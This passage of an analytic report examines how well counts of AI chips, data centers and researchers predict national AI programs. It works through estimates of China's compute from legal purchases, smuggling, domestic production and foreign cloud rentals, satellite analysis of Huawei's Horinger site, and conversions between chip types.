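# How far chip and talent counts predict national AI programs when politics changes

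## What an estimate of a national AI program tries to predict

An estimate of a national AI program is a reasoned judgment about which AI systems a state can build, which it will probably build and which it will use. Intelligence agencies, ministries and independent research groups write such estimates. They usually start with capacity, meaning the chips, facilities, power and skilled people that a state could use for a program. Outsiders can check much of this. Intent, meaning a government's decision or settled wish to build or deploy a given system, is much harder to observe. A country with the capacity to build a system may not intend to, and may use its many chips for search engines and advertising instead.

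An analyst might be asked whether state X will field a frontier military AI system within three years. The analyst has to define the terms before answering. "Field" should mean regular use by the armed forces, not a demonstration. "Frontier" normally refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Without that word in the question, a state needs very little hardware to qualify, so counting its data centers is almost no help in predicting the answer. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine's military runs models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on boards about fourteen times less powerful than one Nvidia H200 data-center chip.

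### Compute, training and running

Compute is the processing power available for training and running AI systems. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a chip's rated speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes estimates of the world's AI hardware, divides a chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The measure uses speeds from specification sheets and doesn't include memory or the speed of the links between chips, which also affect what a cluster can do.

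Training, the stage in which a model learns from data, uses more computing power than any other part of development. Running one copy of the finished model, called inference, takes far less, perhaps a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A popular service needs many more because it runs a great many copies at once. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. But an army with only a few hundred analysts to serve could run a very capable model on too few chips to show up in any national total.

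### The chain from chips to deployment

Between a warehouse of chips and a system in military use lie several steps.

| Stage | How a state gets there | What counting chips reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned or rented | Purchase, home production, smuggling, cloud contracts | Most purchases, few rentals |
| Chips usable | Installation, electricity, networking, staff | An upper limit |
| Chips assigned to the project | A decision by whoever controls them | Nothing |
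| Trained model | Compute, data, methods and skill, plus the will to finish | Whether the compute would suffice |
| Deployed system | A decision to adopt it, then testing and integration | Very little |

The third row is the hardest to estimate because companies own most of the chips in a country. Epoch AI warns that the "China" category in its ownership data refers to firms based there, not to the Chinese government. Access also depends on the type of facility, so *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) separates national supercomputers, large private training clusters and cloud regions. A ministry can direct work to its own supercomputer immediately, but it needs a contract, a law or a seizure to use a private cluster.

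Outsiders struggle to see how even commercial owners divide their chips. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was using 1.6 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. The interval is wide largely because nobody outside Google knows how it splits its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. A defense ministry's split is likely to be even harder to estimate, because the ministry doesn't publish quarterly reports as Google does for its shareholders.

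A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Each stage depends on the one before, so the chance of the final outcome is a product of conditional chances (the upright bar means "given"):

P(deployed) = P(enough usable chips) × P(assigned | usable) × P(trained | assigned) × P(deployed | trained)

If the four factors have invented values of 0.95, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.19. If better satellite pictures and sales records removed all doubt about the chips, the first factor would rise to 1 and the product to 0.20. If instead a reliable source reported that the government had assigned the chips to the project, one of the 0.5 factors would rise to 1 and the product would double to 0.38. A more exact chip count therefore adds very little when a state plainly has the hardware, but it can matter more than everything else combined when the state may not have it, because a first factor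 near zero brings the whole product close to zero.

A state can also acquire a model without training it, by downloading weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that a developer has released or stealing weights that a developer has kept private. As Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, public weights let someone with moderate expertise bypass the large compute requirements of training. An analyst who finds that a state has too few chips to train a frontier model therefore still has to show that it couldn't obtain one from others before ruling out that it will deploy one.

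### Could, likely and doing

The claims that a state could build something, is likely to build it, and is building it each need separate evidence. Intelligence agencies have long distinguished between these claims, especially in the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question about the future or the unknown. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes NIEs as forward-looking by definition, but quotes a participant in the process who insisted that they are judgments, not predictions.

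In the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear program (public portion reprinted in Treverton, 2013, *CIA Support to Policymakers*), U.S. intelligence agencies judged Iran's capacity, activities and intentions separately, with a different degree of confidence in each. They had high confidence that Iran had the scientific, technical and industrial capacity to produce nuclear weapons eventually, if it decided to. They had moderate confidence that it had not restarted its weapons program as of mid-2007. They wrote that they did not know what Iran wanted at that time.

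These claims are also proved wrong in different ways. A "could" claim is wrong if the state makes a serious attempt, with the resources the estimate credited to it, and doesn't succeed within the stated time. No single outcome can disprove a "likely" claim. An analyst's use of "likely" can be proved wrong only over many cases, if events given a 70% chance happen much more or much less than 70% of the time. An "is doing" claim is wrong if records, inspections or the people involved later show that no such project existed on the date of the estimate.

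Capacity is direct evidence only for the first claim. It limits what can be true of the others, but the limit is imperfect because a government may be working hard on something it lacks the means to finish.

Treverton draws a related distinction between puzzles, which have an answer somebody already knows, such as the number of centrifuges in a hall, and mysteries, which have no answer yet because they depend on choices leaders have not made. Whether a project exists today is a puzzle, and the ways to solve it are fairly well understood. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that outsiders can gauge deployed systems by interacting with them or watching their economic effects, but that secret projects require spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews. Whether a state will deploy a system three years from now is at least partly a mystery, since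 even a stolen document cannot settle the question if the cabinet has not decided.

### Political discontinuity

Any forecast of what a state will do assumes something about who will run it. In their 2007 estimate on Iran, US intelligence agencies stated their assumption that the goals and basic structure of the country's leadership would stay much as they had been since 1989, and added that they could not confidently predict a change.

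A political discontinuity is a sudden change of government, policy or state control after which the same capacity serves a different use. For example, a coup might hand a civilian research cluster to the army without changing the chip count. The definition excludes policy reversals that only change who can buy chips, because an analyst can correct for those by revising the count. One such reversal, as Gupta and Reddie recount, began in January 2025, when the US Commerce Department issued a rule governing the spread of advanced chips and models. Within four months, under a new administration, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

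The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid for analysts, sorts surprises by how they come about. It classes coups as deliberate acts by a single actor, and popular uprisings and state collapse as "system shock", which nobody directs. An AI estimate can treat them together, because either may put new people in command of the same data centers. According to the training aid, a system shock can unfold over weeks, months or even years, so "sudden" is best judged relative to the period the estimate covers. An eight-month revolution, for example, is sudden enough to invalidate a three-year forecast.

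Ordinary policy drift is gradual, as when a defense budget grows by a few percent a year or procurement rules loosen in stages. Analysts handle drift by extending the trend. According to *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an essay in the CIA's journal, they do this well, but their accuracy drops steeply once a forecast runs more than a few years out. Drift can add up to a change as large as a coup, but it leaves analysts time to revise the estimate along the way.

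Technical surprise is a separate problem. The government's goals stay the same, but its engineers get more out of the chips than outsiders expected. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cost-efficient models shocked foreign observers. An analyst surprised in this way misjudged what systems could be built with a given supply of chips. Better technical knowledge can correct that error, but it would not have helped with the coup.

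### Why analysts count hardware

Chip counts leave out the decisions on which so much depends, and analysts may use them partly because chips are easy to count. The other inputs are still worse options. Sastry and colleagues rate compute, data, algorithms and talent on how easily outsiders can detect each input, how easily an owner can keep others from using it, how easily anyone can measure it, and how few suppliers it has. Compute is the only input that scores "high" on any of these properties, and it scores "high" on all four.

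Part of the reason is that chips are physical. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it sits in a large building that needs permits and a grid connection. A chip working for one user is also unavailable to everyone else, whereas someone can copy an algorithm overnight and leave no trace. A state could still hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and an analyst who finds the building would not know which models run in it.

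The small number of suppliers also makes chips easier to trace. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Nvidia dominates design, and a handful of vendors account for so much of the market that researchers can trace chips through their accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes totals for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei built from earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and press reports.

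There is no comparable measure of talent. Citation counts favor older researchers and vary by field. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* does not combine national workforce figures into one ranking, because its sources define AI occupations differently.

Gupta and Reddie think this convenience has done harm. They argue that US officials regulated compute because they could count it, and that the proxy gradually became the objective. They are criticizing export controls, but their warning also applies to estimates. People tend to let a number with a confidence interval displace a vaguer judgment about intent, even when the answer depends mostly on intent.

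### The comparison with uranium

Counting chips resembles the older practice of monitoring nuclear material, and Sastry and colleagues compare the two in detail. Miners extract uranium ore and plants enrich it to a low or high grade, much as factories turn raw materials into chips and developers use the chips to train models of lower or higher capability. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data center to an enrichment plant. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both are dual-use, meaning that the equipment can serve civilian and military purposes.

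The comparison with nuclear programs works best for setting limits. A state without enough centrifuges cannot enrich enough uranium for a bomb by a given date, just as one without enough chips cannot train a frontier model by a given date. The comparison works less well for detection, because inspectors rely on uranium's radioactivity to check what they are told, and chips emit nothing similar. The grade of enriched uranium also narrows down its likely uses, whereas a capable model has a huge variety of uses. Released weights have no nuclear counterpart, since knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to get one.

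*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, denies that chips are scarce in the way that enriched uranium is, citing large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. This is a serious objection to controlling chips but a weaker one to counting them, since an analyst can estimate the smuggled share and widen the margin of error.

The commentary's other objection, which is harder for an estimator to address, is that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the value of AI rises by degrees. Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce a forbidden system with its existing capacity, counted from the day it decides to do so. The figure is usable for nuclear weapons because physics determines the endpoint, which is enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. For AI, analysts have to choose the endpoint, so two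 analysts with identical chip counts can report very different breakout times if they choose different ones.

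## Counting a country's AI chips

China is the best worked example because outsiders have a strong reason to count its chips. The United States restricts what Chinese firms may buy, and judging whether the restrictions work requires some idea of what those firms have obtained anyway. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published the fullest public count, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, as a pair of articles in April 2026. In the first, Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip by the route it took to its Chinese user. In the second, Nick Corvino estimated how much work Chinese AI systems do and asked how many chips that would need.

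### Adding up the supply

Zakaria's total is about 2.8 million H100e, the sum of four parts.

| Route | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' public accounts |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Indictments and press investigations, fed into a simulation |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports |
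| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Reported projects and tender documents, fed into a simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Most of the first row comes from the public filings of the sellers, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, which show roughly what they sold to China. Because the chips differ in speed, comparing them requires a common unit, the H100 equivalent (H100e). Nvidia sold Chinese buyers about 1.5 million H20s, a chip it had slowed down to comply with US rules, and these come to only 224,000 H100e. An earlier batch of 116,000 H800s comes to 116,000 H100e, because an H800 has the same rated speed as an H100. There are about thirteen times as many H20s as H800s, but they supply only about twice the compute. The H20s' advantage is larger for running models, since the H20 has a lot of memory.

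Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the domestically made compute, and nine smaller Chinese makers account for the rest. Company reports give fairly good unit counts, but the speed of each chip is less certain, especially for Huawei's.

There are no accounts to read for smuggled and rented chips, so ChinaTalk estimated them with Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives each unknown input a range of plausible values, and a computer picks a random value from each range and calculates the total, many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. The estimate depends heavily on the ranges the analyst chooses. After US prosecutors indicted employees of the server maker Supermicro on charges of diverting some $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware toward China, Zakaria raised the lower limit on smuggling, which increased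 the median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

Smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of the total and about three quarters of its uncertainty. The range for the total is probably too wide. Its low end, 1.8 million, is the sum of the four low ends, and its high end is the sum of the four high ends. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, combining them by the usual rule (the square root of the sum of squares) gives about 2.2 to 4.0 million. This rough calculation does not account for errors that affect the whole count. For example, Zakaria did not subtract chips that have burned out.

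### How much the second count proves

In an article for ChinaTalk, Corvino works from demand, estimating that serving all of China's chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, video generators and surveillance systems takes about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Assuming the chips installed for this work are busy 55% of the time, Corvino puts the installed total at about 431,000 H100e.

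Training needs a separate calculation because it comes in bursts. DeepSeek disclosed that the training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million H800-hours. Corvino raised this figure by half, suspecting that Chinese laboratories understate their compute, and used it as the basis for estimating the training compute of about twenty companies and state-linked groups. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip that runs four months a year at 80% utilization supplies 2,336 hours, which implies about 128,000 H100e. Training and inference together then need at least 558,000 H100e.

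Corvino then divides by 20%, described as the share of all the chips China has ever purchased that are in use at a given moment, to get a national total of 2.8 million. The two authors had not shared their numbers beforehand, and the match with the supply count is striking. But this step multiplies the estimate by five, and the 20% comes from conversations and from the range that other people commonly propose. Using 30% would have given 1.9 million and using 10% would have given 5.6 million, so any supply count between those two figures would have looked like confirmation.

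The two totals may also measure different things. Corvino's covers purchased chips, while Zakaria's includes a million that Chinese firms only rent and falls to 1.8 million without them. The division looks doubtful too, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. If only a fifth of the fleet is working at any moment, the number to divide by one-fifth is the working chips, which are 237,000 for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training. That gives a fleet of 1.4 million.

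So the agreement is decent evidence that China has access to a few million H100e, rather than a few hundred thousand or tens of millions. It does little to show whether the figure is closer to 2 million or 4 million. Zakaria is confident of the number only to within an order of magnitude.

A reader of ChinaTalk's first article pointed to a figure from a Chinese government speech of 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) This would be a useful third check if it were clear whether the figure refers to 8-bit or 16-bit operations. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the figure equals about 0.8 million H100e if it refers to 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit.

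### Why China's share can be 5% or 14%

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute differ by a factor of nearly three. Epoch AI's ownership data give about 5%. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory of how states could enforce AI agreements, cites 1.12 million chips out of 20.2 million, or about 5.5%. The unit is almost certainly H100 equivalents rather than chips, because the world total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk puts the share at "about an eighth", but its own numbers, 2.8 million out of 20 million, give 14%, which is closer to a seventh.

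Both can be right, because they answer different questions. The gap closes almost completely once the missing categories go back in:

| What counts as China's | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally or made at home | 1.1 million | 5 to 6% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 9% |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |

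The table starts with Epoch AI's ownership figure, adds Epoch AI's median for smuggling, and then adds ChinaTalk's median for rentals. Using only ChinaTalk's numbers gives the same second and third rows but a somewhat larger first row, 1.36 million, probably because Zakaria counted about 200,000 H100e from small Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI's data are built around five big designers and leave those chips out.

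A newer figure is close to the middle row. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Customs records show where chips arrive, so they probably include some smuggled chips that an ownership count misses.

Which row an analyst should use depends on the question. The second row is relevant to what a government could seize and use in an emergency, because those chips are inside the country regardless of their paperwork. An analyst forecasting ByteDance's next commercial model should use the third. The first row mainly shows what export controls and domestic factories have officially allowed.

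The definition can change the ranking of suppliers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of compute in China, measured by rated speed. ChinaTalk's figures show the same ranking for legal sales, with about 700,000 H100e from Huawei and 440,000 from Nvidia. Including smuggled chips, nearly all of which are Nvidia's, raises Nvidia's total to almost 900,000 and puts it ahead of Huawei.

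### Rented chips

A chip in a data center in Johor, Malaysia, may belong to the American firm Oracle and be used only by the Chinese firm ByteDance. An ownership count includes it in the total for the United States, a customs count in Malaysia's and an access count in China's. Each count is valid, but an analyst who uses a different method for each country can count the same chip three times. Epoch AI notes that its data track ownership and that most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they use.

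Chinese firms rent AI chips on a large scale, mostly legally. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents, so the deal provides about 37,500 H100 equivalents. Chinese customers have also reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years at a time.

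King (2026) adds up such deals in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* and gets a minimum of about 670,000 H100e. For a maximum, King starts with the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China and to companies that run no cloud service, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting what the American frontier laboratories use leaves 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers lowers the figure to 9 million. This maximum is about thirteen times the minimum, but it counts everything providers could rent out to any customer, Chinese or not. King thinks the true figure is probably near the low end, as does ChinaTalk, which estimates one million.

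The cloud companies could settle much of this from their customer records. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves firms based in China, and none would say.

Chinese firms seem able to use the rented chips for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Zakaria doubts that such runs are practical because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with each other, and they can do that in Johor as well as in Beijing.

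Rented chips are less dependable than owned ones for national programs. The provider can end the contract, the host government can step in, and the United States can stop the supply of new chips. It began to do so in November 2026, when, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, it imposed license requirements on shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. A defense ministry would be unwise to plan a secret project on machines that a foreign company can switch off. Estimates should therefore list rented compute separately, so that readers can include it in a commercial forecast and leave it out of a military one.

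### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Smugglers don't report their sales, so any total has to be estimated from known cases, with an allowance for undetected ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two such estimates, one from the diversion of chips and one from their resale. Its final median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute inside China, and the top of the range is more than half.

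The first calculation counts chips diverted from legal supply chains. Epoch AI listed every case it could find in indictments and investigative reporting, and the alleged amounts total nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of this. One is the Supermicro indictment, which accounts for about 141,000 H100e. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could later catalog only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

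Epoch AI then reduced these amounts because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It counted the Supermicro case at between half and all of its alleged value. It then applied a general discount, assuming that about 80% of what prosecutors and journalists report is accurate. Finally, it divided the remainder by a detection rate, the fraction of all smuggling that comes to light, which it set at 25% with a 90% range of 10% to 80% (a note to the same report gives 10% to 60%). The median result was 530,000 H100e.

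No evidence about chips supports the 25%. Epoch AI borrowed it from research on tax evasion, where about a quarter of offenses come to light, and on corporate fraud, where about a third do. The argument for a fairly high rate is reasonable: when investigators catch a repeat offender, the records expose earlier shipments as well. Still, a guess by analogy has more influence on the answer than anything in the case files. Working backward, 530,000 at a rate of 25% implies about 130,000 H100e of credible detected smuggling. Keeping that fixed and changing only the rate gives:

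| Assumed detection rate | Implied total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 |

The highest total is eight times the lowest. Epoch AI puts the accuracy of the reports at 61% to 94%, and that uncertainty changes the total by a factor of only about one and a half. More indictments would improve the list of cases but would not show how many are missing.

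The second calculation is useful because it does not need the detection rate. It is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when the United States had blocked sales of the H20. It then allowed for chips that reach users without going through a dealer, which it put at roughly 18%. The result was a median of 700,000 H100e, with a wide range of 230,000 to 2.3 million because these inputs are uncertain too.

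Epoch AI averaged the two results, giving more weight to the first. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only to the extent that errors in the two calculations have different causes. But the calculations have several cases in common, and both use press reports.

The estimates from different groups also share sources. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave an earlier estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk adopted that number for its 2024 figure, and Epoch AI took its vendor counts and sales volumes from the same paper. Because of this overlap, close agreement among the three counts as perhaps one and a half independent estimates. ChinaTalk also treated the 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, whereas Epoch AI's comparison puts them at about 103,000 H100e because some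 were older, slower models.

### A gap in the trade statistics

Trade statistics offer another kind of evidence, because two customs services record the same shipment, one as it leaves and the other as it arrives. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, compared the two sets of records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

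At the prices in the Supermicro case, a gap of $3.2 billion would be about 180,000 H100e, or more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median for all smuggling. Adding it to that median could count some machines twice, since they may already be in the list of cases. Some of the gap may also not be contraband, because two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for ordinary reasons. For instance, one may list the country where goods were made and the other the next port on the route. Because the finding doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors noticing the smuggling, it gives some support to the view that known cases are well short of the total.

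Seizures would be a poor guide to the scale. In October 2026 Malaysia stopped a shipment of AI servers worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is about 0.4% of the gap for the previous two years. Document searches find more, but they also miss chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and concluded that its tally almost certainly understates the real volume, because it included only chips that the documents mention by name.

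### From owners to buildings

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips (78%) to a particular company, but has placed only about 15% in identified buildings. The 15% understates how many could be located, because the project looked only for the largest sites. Of the chips not traced to a company, 1.12 million are assigned to China as a whole, so the data don't identify their owners within the country that most interests analysts.

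Researchers find possible data center sites through company announcements and earlier studies, then use building permits, company filings and satellite images to confirm what is there and how big it is. The most useful feature in an image is the cooling equipment, because almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Electricity records also help when a utility will share them, because a data center draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use far less after hours. Some other businesses have the same pattern, including cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 in the United States.

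These methods work well for large facilities. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and needs visibly more cooling equipment than is normal for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can still find most sites of this scale when nobody is trying to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Smaller sites use the same kind of cooling as hospitals and offices, and there are many more of them. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

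The 10,000 figure is less certain than it sounds because it comes from a single open study, in which a computer program learned to recognize data centers in satellite images. In its sample, the program found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The largest it missed drew 3.2 megawatts, so the study doesn't show whether the program can detect facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may already do better.

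The limit hardly affects a national total. A site of 10,000 H100e is less than half a percent of the compute that Chinese firms can use, and even ten missed sites would fall within the margin of error on smuggling. But the limit matters a great deal for establishing whether a particular program exists, since running a finished model for a small staff takes far less than 10,000 H100e.

The data on China is less complete than the data on the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public information to assemble a dataset of more than 500 systems worldwide. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted Epoch AI's data on such clusters. They labeled the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of the chart of planned construction because they had too little information.

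### The Horinger site

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much an outsider can learn about one building complex. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a report for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) began with commercial satellite images of its three zones, whose buildings look nearly identical. They excluded the north zone because it has far too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. That left four buildings with dense cooling. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that the four could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

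They then had to establish which buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored ghost images around them because the blades moved while the satellite was taking its picture. They judged three of the four buildings to be running, with 170 megawatts between them.

The images don't show what is in the racks, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips are installed four months after they are sold. They estimate that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

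The estimate depends heavily on which chips the site uses. An H100 installation needs roughly one kilowatt per chip, according to the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use, so the same 170 megawatts could run about 170,000 H100s. That is double the central estimate and above the top of the range, so an analyst who guessed the wrong supplier would be off by a factor of two even with a perfect power measurement. Huawei chips are a safe assumption at Horinger because Huawei owns the site and makes its own chips. Guessing the supplier would be less safe at a data center whose owner might have bought chips on the gray market.

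Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 1.1 million H100e, roughly 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Colossus 2 alone has as much compute as Epoch AI could assign to all Chinese owners at the end of 2025. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If they do, the three sites together have perhaps a quarter of a million H100e, and most of the roughly 1.8 million in China must be in smaller sites or ones nobody has identified.

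A site can look weaker than it is when compared with the leader. Horinger could complete DeepSeek's V3 training run, which took 2.788 million H800-hours, in about a day and a half at its rated speed. Frontier training runs have since become much larger, and real clusters run slower than their ratings, but having only 81,000 H100e would not seriously hinder a state that wanted a capable model rather than the best one.

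### Keeping the count current

Chip counts go out of date within months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory page that tracks the site through successive images, shows 19,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI expects 104,000 by late December, partly because a local government announced in September that a fourth building had completed its acceptance filing. It projects slower growth after that, to 141,000 in early 2028. The record for the world's largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

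The national figures need the same care. ChinaTalk's total and the 20 million for the world both describe roughly the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, published soon after the two counts, put the total at 2.5 to 2.8 million. Every part of these figures has since changed. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, where ChinaTalk had counted 650,000, a difference of nearly 200,000 H100e. The rest of the world has grown faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of the processors it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than everything that was inside China at the start of the year.

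Chinese-made chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds an AI processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Renting may grow much faster. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, reports a forecast that Chinese access to foreign cloud compute will rise from about 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2.8 million happens to match ChinaTalk's figure for all four routes together. The new American license rules may prevent this growth. If they don't, most of the compute that Chinese firms use will soon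 be abroad, and only the cloud companies will know how much there is.

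## From chips and researchers to working systems

A total in H100 equivalents describes what a country's chips could do if they all ran at their rated speed, all year, on a single job. Real clusters deliver a fraction of that, depending on the chip, the task and the operators' skill. An analyst has to adjust the total for this shortfall before comparing it with the computation a particular model needs.

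### What the common unit hides

The 1.5 million slowed-down H20s that Nvidia sold to Chinese firms count as only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 moves data between memory and processor at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.3 for the H100. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights again for every few characters of text and does little arithmetic on them, so memory speed limits how fast it can write. Measured by memory speed alone, those H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times the H100e figure. For training, which requires a lot of arithmetic, the H100e figure is much more accurate.

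H100e ratings also don't reflect how fast Huawei's newest chips move data. Epoch AI (2026) describes two versions of the Ascend 950 that share a processor and so have the same rating, about half an H100. One version moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second and the other at 4. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, so it probably uses a slower kind in the first version, which it sells for processing prompts rather than generating answers.

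An investor meeting gave outsiders a chance to check how Chinese engineers convert between chips themselves. In July 2026 a transcript leaked in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly valued 16,000 Huawei accelerators at about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, tested this four-to-one ratio and found that it depends on the task:

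| Task | Huawei chips needed to match one Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|
| Holding and moving data in memory | About 2 |
| Raw arithmetic, or generating text | 3 to 5 |
| Training a frontier model | 8 to 10 |

These ratios make a large difference to the Horinger data center, which mostly holds Huawei's older Ascend 910C. On paper, a 910C is equivalent to 0.76 of an H100. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's own tests put it at about 0.60. If eight to ten 910Cs match one GB300 in a large training run, and a GB300 counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, each 910C is worth only 0.25 to 0.31. Horinger's 81,000 H100e would then train a model about as fast as 30,000 H100s. Because the last step relies on Cunningham's model of the hardware and not on a measured run, it justifies widening the estimate but not replacing it.

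### Losses inside the cluster

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, disclosed in June 2026 that it had trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Cunningham reconstructed the run. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, a token being a short piece of text. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. LongCat has 1.6 trillion but uses only about 48 billion at a time.) Meituan trained on about 35 trillion tokens, which gives:

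6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

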